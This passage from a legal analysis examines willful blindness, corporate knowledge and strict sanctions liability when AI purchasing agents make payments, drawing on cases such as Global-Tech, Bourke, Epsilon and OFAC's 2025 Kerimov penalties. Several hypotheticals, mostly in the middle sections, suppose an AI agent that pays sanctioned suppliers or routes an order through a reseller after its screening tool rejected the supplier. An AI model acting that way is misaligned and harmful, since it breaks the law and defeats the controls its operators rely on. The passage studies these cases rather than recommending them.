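Bribery cases show how the doctrine applies to someone who leaves the forbidden act to others. In the Second Circuit's *USA v. Bourke* (2011), also known as *United States v. Kozeny*, Frederic Bourke had invested in a plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company. The promoter, Viktor Kozeny, had a reputation for fraud. Kozeny's side agreed to pay officials an "entry fee" of $8 to $12 million and to give them two thirds of the profits. A jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials, and of lying to the FBI.

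Prosecutors argued mainly that Bourke knew about the bribes, citing testimony from Kozeny's lawyer that he had told Bourke about them. They offered willful blindness as an alternative, and the appeals court found plenty of evidence for it. Bourke and another investor had set up separate American companies to protect US investors from liability, and Bourke joined those companies' boards instead of the board of Kozeny's company. In a recorded phone call, he wondered aloud what he should do if someone at dinner mentioned having paid an official ten million dollars. His own lawyer testified to warning him that he could not just look the other way.

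The court also let prosecutors show that a more careful investor's lawyer had met Kozeny's lawyer, asked about the deal and advised against it. Bourke had access to Kozeny's lawyer too. This suggested that Bourke had a reason for not asking, though it did not prove what he believed. According to Mondaq's *Is conscious avoidance sufficient to establish knowledge under the FCPA?*, the court imposed a $1 million fine and a prison term one day longer than a year.

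Bourke's words and his choice of which boards to join helped convict him. A principal who uses an AI agent may not need to set up companies or discuss worries with anyone, so the equivalent evidence will often be in the agent's settings.

### Blind-eye knowledge in England

English lawyers speak of "blind-eye knowledge," after Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to retreat. The main modern authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). A fire had destroyed a ship, and the insurers could refuse to pay if the owners had known that it was unfit for sea. The owners had managed their ships poorly, and fires had already damaged others in the fleet. The Lords still ruled for the owners because the insurers had not proved that they deliberately avoided the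 truth.

*Good faith and the 'blind eye'* (Liability Risk and Insurance) summarizes the test as requiring that the owners suspected or believed the ship was unseaworthy and deliberately decided not to investigate. Lord Clyde, quoted in *Equitable liability of third parties* (Oxford University Press), required "a conscious reason for blinding the eye." A decision not to look can therefore be enough, even without the kind of detour Posner described. That would make it easier to apply the doctrine to a principal who decides not to read an agent's log. But Lord Scott added that the suspicion must be firmly grounded and aimed at specific facts, so general unease about a market would not count.

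### Is it as bad as knowing?

The usual justification for the doctrine is that willfully blind people are as culpable as those who know. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, questioned this when he dissented alone in *Global-Tech*. He compared a lawyer who knowingly presents a client's false testimony with a defense lawyer who avoids learning whether the client is lying. He thought it was not obvious that they are equally guilty, since the second lawyer may have a good reason for not asking. He also argued that even if two states of mind are equally bad, judges should not replace the one named in a statute with the other.

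Husak and Callender had made a similar argument in a 1994 article that Kennedy cited. They argued that willfully ignorant people may sometimes be as culpable as knowing ones but still lack knowledge. In their view, convicting them of a crime that requires knowledge therefore violates the principle that people can be punished only under a law that covers what they did. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch defends a narrower version of the equal-culpability claim. He argues, roughly, that willfully ignorant people are as culpable as knowing ones if they committed a serious enough breach of a duty to inform themselves.

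Sarch's version suits AI agents better than the blanket claim. Switching off a free screening tool in a risky market is a worse breach than leaving a thousand-page log unread after an ordinary purchase, so it makes sense to treat them differently. His account requires someone to define the duty, which is hard for a technology with few settled practices. It also doesn't answer Kennedy's objection about statutory language. Legislators can meet that objection by defining knowledge broadly, as Congress did in the FCPA, or by requiring only "reason to know," a standard found in some sanctions rules.

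### Believing something about the future

The marijuana in Jewell's car and SEB's patent already existed when the defendants avoided learning about them. A manager who gives an AI agent a job may believe that it will pay a sanctioned supplier, but that belief is a prediction, because the agent has not yet chosen a supplier.

This matters under the Model Penal Code, from which courts took the idea of high probability. A comment quoted in *Jewell* limits the rule to "a matter of existing fact" and excludes the results of the defendant's conduct. For results, the Code requires awareness that they are practically certain. The FCPA has a similar division: a result must be "substantially certain," while awareness of a high probability can be enough for a circumstance. A manager who thinks a breach 75 percent likely might therefore know about it if it is a circumstance and not know about it if it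 is a result. (No court has put a number on "high probability.")

A prosecutor could restate the prediction as an existing fact. In *Giovanetti*, the question was whether Janis knew, when he rented out the house, that it was "destined" for gambling, which depended on what the tenant already intended. An AI agent has no plan before it receives its instructions, but it does have tendencies that repeated trial runs can reveal. If it nearly always picks a sanctioned supplier, that tendency exists before the real order. So does the state of the market, including whether any lawful seller can meet the manager's price. A manager who believes that the agent has this tendency, or that no lawful seller can meet the price, and avoids checking is closer to Jewell than the Code's distinction suggests. Courts might not accept this restatement, because almost any prediction can be reworded as a belief about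 present tendencies.

Willful blindness can also apply when a task runs for weeks. Once the agent has made its first payment to a listed supplier, that payment is an existing fact, and a manager who then suspects it and leaves the agent running can be willfully blind to what the agent is doing. The doctrine is hardest to apply to a single quick purchase that is over before anyone has a reason to look.

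### One purchase among thousands

An AI agent can make far more purchases than a clerk, and a company may be sure that some will be illegal without suspecting any one in particular. Kenneth Simons, in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), distinguishes this "statistical" knowledge from knowledge about an individual act. A construction company may be practically certain that some worker will die over decades of building skyscrapers, but if one does, courts do not normally treat the company as having knowingly killed that worker.

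Suppose an agent makes 2,000 purchases a year, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of going to a sanctioned supplier. The expected number of illegal purchases is 2,000 × 0.005, or 10. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.995^2000, or about 99.996 percent. The company can be practically certain that it will break the law this year, even though it can truthfully say that each purchase was 99.5 percent likely to be lawful.

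The answer changes if the company sorts its purchases. Suppose nearly all the illegal ones involve new resellers, and most of those involve resellers that refuse to name their owners.

| Group of purchases | Number | Expected illegal purchases | Chance for each purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| From new resellers | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| From new resellers that refuse to name their owners | 12 | 9 | 75% |

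An employee who sees that a purchase belongs in the last row has good reason to believe it is probably illegal. A company that never sorts its purchases has only the figure in the first row. If the company suspects that sorting would reveal a group like the one in the last row and forbids anyone to do it, the company seems willfully blind to the group's existence. The charge may require knowledge about each payment in the group, and it is unclear whether this blindness would count as such knowledge.

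What prosecutors must prove also depends on the offense. Janis was charged with helping an illegal gambling business, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that he knew about a particular bet. They could similarly charge a conspiracy or a continuing scheme, for which the overall pattern might be enough. Where an offense covers only a single payment, a company that does more business is more certain of breaking the law but no easier to convict.

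### What counts as a deliberate step

Pentalpha withheld a fact from its lawyer, and Bourke stayed off a board. The equivalent ways to avoid knowledge when using an AI agent are less familiar, and some are also routine computer administration.

Disabling alerts is the closest to Posner's detour, because the information would have reached someone if the company had done nothing. The case of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution ads, is a partial precedent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts that prosecutors cited the site's cap on alerts to a child-protection organization as evidence of intent. But those alerts went to outsiders, so the cap did not keep Backpage itself ignorant.

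Switching off logs before a task, or having the system erase them within minutes, can prevent anyone from learning what the agent did. Deleting them a month later destroys evidence and may itself be a crime, but it does not show that anyone was avoiding knowledge at the time of the payment. Companies also have innocent reasons to keep few logs, such as privacy rules and storage costs. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), the Ninth Circuit declined to require prosecutors to prove that a defendant avoided knowledge in order to have a defense. Under *Global-Tech*, however, the defendant must still have acted to avoid learning the fact, and a retention policy written for privacy reasons does not meet that test.

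A prompt that specifies only the desired results is weaker evidence of willful blindness. It resembles Pentalpha's conduct if the manager has a warning about certain sellers and leaves it out, because the agent then searches without the one fact that would have changed its search. Otherwise the manager has only given a short instruction, as managers often do, even though experiments suggest that vague goals make cheating more likely.

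Failing to read a long record is even weaker evidence of willful blindness. Someone who never opens the log is in the same position as Janis, who never drove past his house. But reading a log used to take days, and an AI system can now search it in seconds, so a manager who won't type "Did we pay anyone on the sanctions list?" is harder to excuse than one who won't read 4,000 pages. Whether the manager is willfully blind depends on whether declining such an easy check is a deliberate step to avoid knowing or only a lack of curiosity.

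In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) think that a company could face criminal charges if it knows that its agent operates in high-risk places, or deals with poorly vetted parties, and deliberately avoids sanctions screening. They cite *Global-Tech* but no case about an AI agent. This is a fairly broad view, and their wording seems to cover both a company that decides never to install a screening tool and one that switches a tool off. Posner's distinction would count more heavily against the company that switches its tool off, although both companies end up equally ignorant.

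### Measuring the check that nobody ran

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a formula for what a company knows or could easily find out. His premise is that a company's databases and AI systems are part of its mind, so its knowledge should depend on how quickly and reliably it can get an answer. He scores each available way of checking a fact:

score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

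Here *T* is the time or other resources the check takes, *τ* is a reference time that varies with context, and *e* is the total chance of error. If errors in finding the information, generating an answer and verifying it are independent and have probabilities *r*, *g* and *v*, then *e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*). The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available check. If that score reaches a threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact under the formula.

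A screening tool might need one second per supplier, generate no text, and have a 2 percent error in finding names and a 3 percent error in verifying them. Its total error would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5 percent. With a reference time of ten seconds, its score would be 0.95 / 1.1, or about 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in a simulation.

Perrier then matches the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good check, and constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known) if a good check was available. Willful blindness involves deliberately not running an easy and nearly certain check despite being aware of a high probability of wrongdoing. In his example, a regulator warns a financial firm about patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. An employee could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager orders staff not to run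 any new screens until the next audit.

The manager's order would be good evidence of willful blindness even without the formula. The formula measures how easy the check was, which weakens the excuse that the fact was too hard to find. It does not measure whether anyone believed the fact was probable. A company with excellent software could score 0.86 on thousands of facts that no one there has ever suspected, and under *Global-Tech* it would not be willfully blind to any of them.

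The result also depends heavily on the reference time. Suppose an employee can trace a supplier's owners perfectly in two hours. This check scores about 0.001 with a reference time of ten seconds and 0.92 with a reference time of one day. Perrier leaves the choice to context, so a court would have to decide how much effort is reasonable before it could use the formula, and the parties would mostly be arguing about that.

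A tool with a high accuracy score can also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a tool is right 95 percent of the time about both lawful and sanctioned suppliers, and it screens the 2,000 purchases in the earlier example, 10 of which are illegal. On average, it will catch 9.5 of the illegal purchases and wrongly flag 99.5 of the 1,990 lawful ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be correct. A manager who ignores one alarm has not necessarily ignored a high probability that the purchase is illegal, though ignoring all of them is much harder to defend.

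Perrier tested the idea on two invented companies with 62 invented documents. One company used a keyword search and the other a modern AI search. The company with AI search scored 0.83 on all four test questions, while the one with keyword search scored about 0.63 on two and zero on the others. Perrier calls this a toy model, and since he set the speeds himself, it mainly illustrates the formula. It also reveals a loophole, because the company with worse software counted as knowing less, so a company could lower its score by removing a good tool. Perrier partly avoids this by counting tools that a company could easily have adopted, but then the dispute is over which tools were "available."

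### Knowledge divided between staff and software

In a large company, one person may know that a market is risky, another that the screening is off, and a third that a payment went out. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the main American case on combining such knowledge. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000 but totaling more, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew all three parts. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a company that divides up its work should not escape liability just because its knowledge is divided up too.

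Courts have not extended this very far. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit refused to let a jury find that a company had a guilty state of mind by combining innocent pieces of knowledge held by different employees. Combining the facts that employees know is easier to justify than combining their attitudes. If one employee suspects that some sellers are under sanctions, and another, who suspects nothing, disables the screening tool to make the system faster, it does not follow that anyone disabled the tool because of the suspicion.

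The missing element may be in the agent's own records. Suppose the agent's log contains the entry "supplier matches sanctions list, proceeding." If a clerk had written that, the clerk's knowledge would normally count as the company's. But an AI agent is legally a tool, so it has no knowledge to attribute to the company. Perrier's premise supports the opposite conclusion, that the company did know, because he treats the log as part of the company's memory.

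A rule for when a company knows what is in its records should consider what its AI agent did with the information. If the agent finds a supplier on the list and orders through a reseller for that reason, the company's business has used the fact, and the company is in a poor position to deny knowing it. An unread document that affected no decision is different. If everything in storage counted as knowledge, a company would "know" millions of facts that no human had seen, and an offense that requires knowledge would become close to strict liability. But a company could let software handle all the incriminating facts if they didn't count until a human read them.

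Such a rule would suit civil penalties better than criminal ones, because courts would be reluctant to convict on knowledge that no person had. It could also discourage companies from keeping logs, since every entry might count against them. It would work only if a second rule treated the unexplained absence of a log at least as severely as an incriminating log.

### The results-only instruction and the avoided knowledge

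A manager who gives the results-only instruction knows that a lawful purchase on those terms is unlikely, but need not think a breach is likely, because the agent might find nothing and say so. The manager could put the chance of a lawful purchase at 10 percent, no purchase at 50 percent and a breach at 40 percent. Even a stronger belief that a breach would occur would concern a future result, and setting a price and deadline is not a step to avoid learning anything. A prosecutor probably could not prove willful blindness from a single order, but might prove recklessness if the offense allows it.

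A second order would be riskier for the manager. By then the parts have arrived at an implausible price, the first payment has been made, and its recipient can be identified from the log. If the manager tells the staff not to look and sends the same instruction again, the second purchase could meet both parts of the *Global-Tech* test. But what the manager learns or avoids learning after the first payment cannot establish the mental element for that payment.

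In the avoided knowledge case, the company clearly took a deliberate step, because it switched off its screening tool and logs. It is harder to show that the company believed the agent would very probably pay a sanctioned firm, which requires more than suspecting that such firms are active in the market. If one seller in ten is sanctioned and the agent is no more likely to choose those sellers than others, the chance of paying one is 10 percent. If sanctioned sellers offer the lowest prices and the agent buys on price, the chance could be 80 percent.

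The prosecutor's best evidence of belief may be the company's avoidance. The Supreme Court drew an inference from Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer, and jurors could similarly ask why a company would disable a free safeguard unless it expected bad news. A record of false alarms or a written privacy policy would weaken that inference, and an email warning about particular sellers would strengthen it. The case would also be much stronger if the same person had the suspicion and ordered the tool switched off. Without such a person, or a market in which most sellers are sanctioned, the company may well have been reckless but not willfully blind, in which case it could not be convicted of an offense that requires knowledge.

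## Sanctions liability for indirect dealings through intermediaries

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces most US sanctions, can generally impose civil penalties on a company for a payment by its AI agent that violated sanctions, without proving that anyone knew of the violation or intended it. An intermediary therefore gives a principal much less protection against these penalties than it does in ordinary criminal law.

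### Blocked persons and the 50 Percent Rule

OFAC publishes a list of "blocked" people and organizations. US persons (citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States) must freeze any property of a blocked person that comes into their possession. They also may not deal with a blocked person, directly or indirectly. Paying a blocked supplier's cousin breaks the rule if the cousin is collecting the money for the supplier.

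The ban covers all property in which a blocked person has an "interest." To decide whether someone has an interest, OFAC looks past the paperwork, as tax courts do, and considers who really controls the property and benefits from it. A buyer can rarely find this out about a new supplier, so OFAC also has a simpler test, the 50 Percent Rule. If blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of a company, directly or through other companies, that company is blocked too, even if it is not on the list. For example, a company is blocked if one blocked person owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent. A company whose only blocked owner holds 49 percent is not automatically blocked, even if that person makes every decision. The rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control," according to OFAC guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026). But OFAC warned in 2014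 that such companies call for caution.

Most of these programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A civil penalty under the act can reach $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal punishment requires a "willful" violation, which roughly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

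### Selling through a distributor

Civil liability is not strict for every indirect dealing. Because an exporter who sells to a foreign dealer loses control of the goods, the Iran sanctions make the exporter liable for such a sale only if it knew, or had "reason to know," that the dealer specifically intended to send the goods on to Iran.

The main case is the D.C. Circuit's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017). Epsilon, a California wholesaler of car stereos, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra, a distributor in Dubai, between 2008 and 2012. OFAC fined it $4,073,000. Epsilon objected that there was no proof the goods had reached Iran. The court held that OFAC didn't need to prove this, because exporting means sending goods, whether or not they have arrived.

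Asra's English-language website advertised its sales network in Iran and listed dealers only there. Epsilon had copied photos from that site into a gallery labeled "Iran" on its own website. The court found this evidence sufficient for liability on the first 34 shipments. But before and during the last five, an Asra manager had emailed Epsilon about opening a shop in Dubai, and OFAC had not explained why it disbelieved those emails. The court sent the liability findings on those five shipments back to OFAC, along with the whole penalty. Judge Silberman, dissenting in part, would have sent back the whole case because he thought OFAC had been unclear about whether it needed to prove that the goods reached Iran.

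"Reason to know" is much easier to prove than willful blindness. OFAC only has to show that available information indicated the exporter's goods were bound for Iran, not that the exporter believed this or took steps to avoid the truth. Under this standard, Nicholas Janis, who rented out a house to gamblers and asked no questions, might well have lost.

AI agents could make the standard stricter in practice, because they can read every distributor's website in minutes.

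### The oligarch's nephew

In 2025 OFAC penalized two American investment firms over money from Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch whom it had blocked on April 6, 2018. He had invested through offshore companies owned by the Delaware-based Heritage Trust, and his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, spoke for him.

Senior managers of GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, visited Kerimov's estate in France in 2016 and persuaded him to put $20 million into a US company. From then on they dealt with his nephew. After OFAC blocked Kerimov, GVA asked counsel for a legal opinion. Counsel wrongly concluded that the offshore investor was not blocked, since no listed person nominally owned half of it, but warned GVA that no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov even indirectly. GVA then signed one transfer of his stake and tried three times to sell or distribute his investments, working through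 the nephew. OFAC (2025) found that GVA had acted willfully and imposed the maximum penalty of $215,988,868.

Most of the penalty, $214 million, was twice the total value of the four dealings, which involved $18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million, or $107 million in all. The other $1,988,868 was for handing over documents 28 months late, at $71,031 a month. Three of the four dealings never went through, but they counted in full because sanctions law also forbids attempts.

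IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, looked more careful. After OFAC blocked Kerimov, the firm consulted sanctions lawyers, ran the names in its documents through a screening service and obtained written assurances that no sanctioned person was behind the money. These checks found no problem, but IPI had not told its lawyers that one of its senior people had met Kerimov at his estate or knew that Kerimov's nephew represented him. Over the next four years, the firm dealt with the offshore company 51 times. OFAC (2025) concluded that IPI had reason to know it was dealing with Kerimov indirectly, and the firm settled for $11,485,352.

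Like the fryer manufacturer Pentalpha, IPI asked for legal advice without disclosing the crucial facts. OFAC did not have to decide whether IPI had withheld them on purpose, because those facts were enough to give IPI reason to know.

An AI agent could easily repeat IPI's mistake. It would screen every name in the file and find no match, because an executive knew the important fact but it wasn't in the file. A clean screening result is therefore a weak defense for a company whose staff know relevant facts that they haven't given the agent.

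### The advisory on sham transactions

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an advisory published on March 31, generalizes from these cases. In a sham transaction, a blocked person gives up property on paper but keeps an interest in it, so the property stays blocked regardless of who holds the title. One oligarch transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. A company blocked for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name, with new nominal owners, and continued its business.

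The advisory lists seven red flags:

- The terms of the transfer make no commercial sense.
- The new owner is a relative or close associate.
- The transfer has no clear purpose, or the new owner knows nothing about the business.
- The ownership structure is needlessly complex and runs through high-risk jurisdictions.
- The blocked person is still involved in using or managing the property.
- The transfer took place around the time OFAC blocked the person.
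- People answer questions about the blocked person evasively.

No flag or combination of flags is conclusive. OFAC wants companies to consider the "totality of circumstances" if they have information that a blocked person once had an interest in the property. The advisory is not legally binding, but it indicates how OFAC will interpret the binding rules.

Davis Polk, a law firm, objects that the advisory undermines the 50 Percent Rule. Companies had understood the rule as a bright line that gave up some of the sanctions' reach in exchange for clarity. Now a company may count as blocked because a blocked person can influence it, regardless of ownership. Many of the red flags also have innocent explanations. Rich people often put assets in trust for their children, and an honest sale is likely to happen soon after OFAC blocks the seller, because the seller then needs to get out. Davis Polk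 also complains that OFAC gives no example of how a company could clear a red flag, and that OFAC penalized firms that had relied on legal advice about the rule.

The objection to a clear line is that evaders know exactly how much ownership to give up. Vladimir Potanin, another blocked oligarch, moved a Cypriot company into four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his children. If only formal ownership mattered, the transfer could have freed the company's money. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* adds that the rule was never a complete test. It determines a company's status, but US persons must still avoid dealings in which a blocked person has any interest.

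OFAC can stop evasion and keep the bright line by adding front companies to its list. But it listed Potanin's foundations in June 2024, a year and a half after it had blocked Potanin himself, and money can move much faster than that. The functional test covers the period before a front company is listed. The 2025 cases are also less threatening to honest companies than Davis Polk suggests, because people at both firms involved had met Kerimov in person. However, the advisory's wording is broader than those facts, and OFAC has not yet shown how it would treat a company that knew only about two or three red flags.

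The change makes screening harder to automate, because simple software can add up ownership percentages, but weighing seven red flags takes judgment. A company can delegate that judgment to an AI agent, but it will be responsible for the agent's mistakes.

### What a $40,000 payment can cost

Suppose the payment to the sanctioned supplier in the test cases was $40,000. OFAC would start from a base penalty that depends on whether the violation was "egregious" and whether the company reported it voluntarily. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) define an egregious case as a particularly serious one, with emphasis on whether the company was willful or reckless and what its managers knew or had reason to know.

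The legal maximum is the larger of $377,700 and twice the value of the payment. Twice the value of this payment is $80,000, so the maximum is $377,700. OFAC (2025) set the $377,700 figure in January 2025, and it still applies. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that agencies could not calculate an increase because a government shutdown left the price index for October 2025 unpublished.

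| | Company reported it voluntarily | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the payment: $20,000 | Amount from a fixed schedule: $50,000 |
| Egregious | Half the maximum: $188,850 | The maximum: $377,700 |

For the same payment, the highest penalty is almost nineteen times the lowest. *Epsilon* shows how much treating violations as egregious can raise the penalty. OFAC's base penalty for the first 34 shipments was $2,823,000, which was less than the goods were worth. The last five shipments were worth only $35,629, but their base penalty was $1,250,000 because OFAC had already sent Epsilon a warning letter and therefore treated them as egregious.

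OFAC then adjusts the base penalty. A company with a clean record for the previous five years can get up to 25 percent off. One that didn't report the violation but cooperated substantially can generally get 25 to 40 percent off, which would reduce a $50,000 base penalty to between $30,000 and $37,500. OFAC also gives credit for good controls, such as screening and supervision, but at no fixed rate. If the violation is minor, it may send a warning letter instead of imposing a penalty.

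A report normally earns the discount only if the company makes it before a government agency discovers the violation, or at the same time. The report doesn't count if a bank blocked the payment and was required to report it. A company therefore needs to learn quickly what its agent has done, which gives it a financial reason to keep logs and read them. This partly offsets the worry that every log entry is potential evidence against the company.

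### When an AI agent chooses the payee

For civil liability, it hardly matters that an AI agent chose the supplier. The company paid a blocked person, and nobody has to prove what the company or the agent knew. This also removes the difficulty of statistical knowledge, since a company whose agent makes ten illegal purchases among 2,000 has committed ten violations, whatever it knew.

Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to decide whom to pursue, and how hard, by looking at control, knowledge and benefit:

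- *Control:* who funded the account, set the agent's permissions, approved its payments and could have stopped them.
- *Knowledge:* who had, or could have had, the screening results and other warning signs.
- *Benefit:* who gained from the payment or from using the agent.

They expect liability to fall first on the company that deploys the agent, because it usually supplies the money, sets the goal and gets the goods. They also warn that if an agent can't pause to ask a human about a suspicious payment, the authorities may treat that as evidence of poor controls.

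This is a prediction. In July 2026, Enzer and colleagues described the first enforcement action over an AI agent's payment as still to come. The closest cases may be two from 2025 that Sidley mentions, which involved digital-asset transactions with people in sanctioned countries. In those cases, OFAC stressed automatic checks such as screening customers' IP addresses.

OFAC's guidelines are older than AI agents but address some likely excuses. In 2009 a commenter asked OFAC to promise not to hold companies with a reasonable compliance program responsible for "rogue employees". OFAC refused and said the outcome would depend on the facts. A company that blames a rogue AI agent is unlikely to do better, especially since it cannot point to a guilty employee. Another commenter wanted OFAC to drop "reason to know" from its penalty factors, and OFAC replied that this would invite willful blindness.

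The functional reading of "interest" is less useful than strict liability in cases involving AI agents, because it is meant for intermediaries on the blocked person's side, such as Kerimov's nephew, and a purchasing agent is on the buyer's side. But blocked persons can use AI agents too. OFAC's cases against GVA and IPI relied on visits to a French estate and dealings with a relative. If a front company's AI agent negotiates with a buyer's AI agent, there is no such personal contact, and the buyer may have no reason to know who is behind the front company. The buyer would still be strictly liable for the payment, but evidence that the case is egregious would be harder to find.

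### What strict liability costs

Under this system, precautions cost honest companies more than penalties do. If each of the ten illegal purchases is worth $40,000, and the company finds and reports all of them, the base penalties total $200,000 a year. If OFAC discovers the purchases first, the total is $500,000. Both amounts are less than 1 percent of the $80 million the company spends on its 2,000 purchases. OFAC would probably not penalize every illegal purchase, since it considers a company's total volume of transactions and, according to Sidley, announced only 14 enforcement actions in 2025.

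Screening may well cost more, because of false alarms (about 100 a year with the 95 percent accurate tool described earlier). The company has to investigate these or drop the suppliers, who then lose business despite having done nothing wrong. Suppliers in countries near a sanctioned one, or with complicated family ownership, are likely to lose the most. AI agents could reduce this cost by investigating alarms cheaply, or increase it if companies tell them to reject anything doubtful.

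Legislatures seldom impose strict liability on conduct as ordinary as paying a supplier, but it is easier to accept for sanctions. Sanctions are meant to keep money from the target, and a payment defeats that purpose whether or not the payer knew where the money was going. Evidence of what the payer knew is often abroad or inside the company. Strict liability also carries a fine rather than prison, and OFAC can reduce the fine, waive it or license a transaction in advance.

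Perhaps most important, OFAC publishes a list of sanctioned parties, so a buyer can look up a supplier's name before paying. There is no similar way to check whether an AI agent's email will defame someone. This makes strict liability fairer for sanctions than for most other wrongs an AI agent might commit. It also strengthens Davis Polk's criticism, because the more OFAC relies on hidden influence, the less a buyer can learn from the list.

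### Fines and prosecutions in the four test cases

Assuming the manager knew the payment was unlawful, the breach they ordered is both a civil violation and a crime. The manager could go to prison. The company's base penalty would be the full $377,700, or $188,850 if its senior management discovered the payment and reported it first.

The company is liable under the results-only instruction too, although liability was harder to establish under the other doctrines. The dispute would be about the size of the penalty. OFAC's guidelines treat ignoring warning signs as a mark of recklessness, and the manager knew that a lawful purchase on those terms was unlikely. The base penalty is $377,700 if OFAC considers this reckless enough to be egregious, and $50,000 otherwise. A vague instruction could therefore save the company up to $327,700 compared with an explicit order. It could also keep the manager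 out of prison, since prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness.

Under its guidelines, OFAC considers whether an arrangement was "designed or implemented with the intent to prevent or shield" the company from knowing about the conduct, or had that effect but served a legitimate purpose. If the company switched off its screening tool and logs to stay ignorant, OFAC can treat the case as egregious without proving that anyone thought a breach was highly probable. The company also can't get a reduced penalty for reporting a payment it doesn't know about. If the missing logs include records that OFAC requires companies to keep, the company faces a further penalty of up to $73,011.

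But OFAC has to discover the payment first. With logging turned off, OFAC would depend mostly on banks and informants, and a company that has replaced its purchasing clerks with an AI agent has fewer employees who could inform on it.

In the unforeseen breach, the company is strictly liable for paying a blocked supplier indirectly, even though the reseller passed the screening. The "reason to know" standard in *Epsilon* doesn't help the company, because it applies to certain exports and the company was buying. If the company reports the payment promptly, the base penalty is $20,000, which a clean record could reduce to $15,000, and OFAC might issue only a warning letter.

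The log could complicate this if it shows that the agent ordered from the reseller because the screening tool had rejected the supplier. OFAC's guidelines focus on what a company's supervisors and managers knew, so the agent's records alone should not make the case egregious. But if the managers did not read that log entry for months while the agent kept ordering from the same reseller, OFAC could reasonably conclude that they had reason to know about the later payments.

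## Rules that forbid circumvention itself

An anti-evasion rule makes it a violation to get around another rule. US banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a customer deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, the bank has nothing to report, and the customer has no duty to report. Congress therefore made it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid the report.

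A court could try to reach the same customer through substance over form, treating the two deposits as one, but judges are reluctant to stretch a criminal rule this way. With an anti-evasion rule they don't have to, because the legislature has already made the evasion illegal. These rules vary in wording, and for AI agents the most important difference is the state of mind they require.

### Evading, causing, attempting and conspiring

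OFAC uses nearly the same anti-evasion clause in many of its sanctions programs. One version, *Evasions; attempts; causing violations; conspiracies* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers five kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | What the authorities must show | If an AI agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Evading or avoiding a ban | The transaction got round the ban | The route the agent chose can be enough |
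| Having the purpose of evading | Somebody wanted to get round the ban, even if the plan failed | A human must have had the purpose, because legally the agent has none |
| Causing a violation | The defendant brought a violation about | A company can be liable if its agent gets an unsuspecting bank to pay a blocked supplier |
| Attempting a violation | The defendant tried | The order to the agent may be the attempt |
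| Conspiring | Two or more people agreed to violate the ban | A manager and an agent cannot conspire, because the agent is not a person |

A manager who tells a clerk to pay a sanctioned supplier has probably formed a conspiracy as soon as the clerk agrees. If the manager instead gives the order to an AI agent, prosecutors need a second human for a conspiracy charge, but they can still charge an attempt.

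Congress amended the underlying statute in 2007 to cover causing violations and conspiring to commit them, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023). The word "cause" is useful against people who work through intermediaries. For example, a foreign trader whom US sanctions don't directly bind can still be liable for causing an American bank to process a forbidden payment. *Violations*, a rule of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), goes further and also forbids anyone to "induce," "permit" or "approve" a prohibited act. "Permit" suits AI agents well because a manager who notices a suspicious order and lets the agent carry on has arguably permitted it without giving any instruction.

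The clause adds little in civil cases, where a company is already strictly liable if its agent pays a blocked supplier. Prosecutors seeking a criminal penalty must prove willfulness, whichever of the five kinds of conduct they charge.

### Accepting the risk

The EU has a lower standard, which comes from a case about the sale of a furnace. German prosecutors alleged that Mohsen Afrasiabi, the director of Emen Survey, a company in Tehran, was buying for an Iranian missile group on the EU's sanctions list. In July 2007 the German manufacturer FCT Systeme delivered a furnace to Emen Survey that could be used to make missile parts. FCT's director allegedly knew who the order was for and hid this from the German export office. FCT's engineers installed the furnace in March 2008, but not its software. After a warning from the export office, the director left the software uninstalled, and the furnace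 never made anything for the missile group.

A court in Düsseldorf asked the EU's highest court what counts as circumvention and what state of mind it requires. The answers are in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 December 2011* (2011), which lawyers call *Afrasiabi*:

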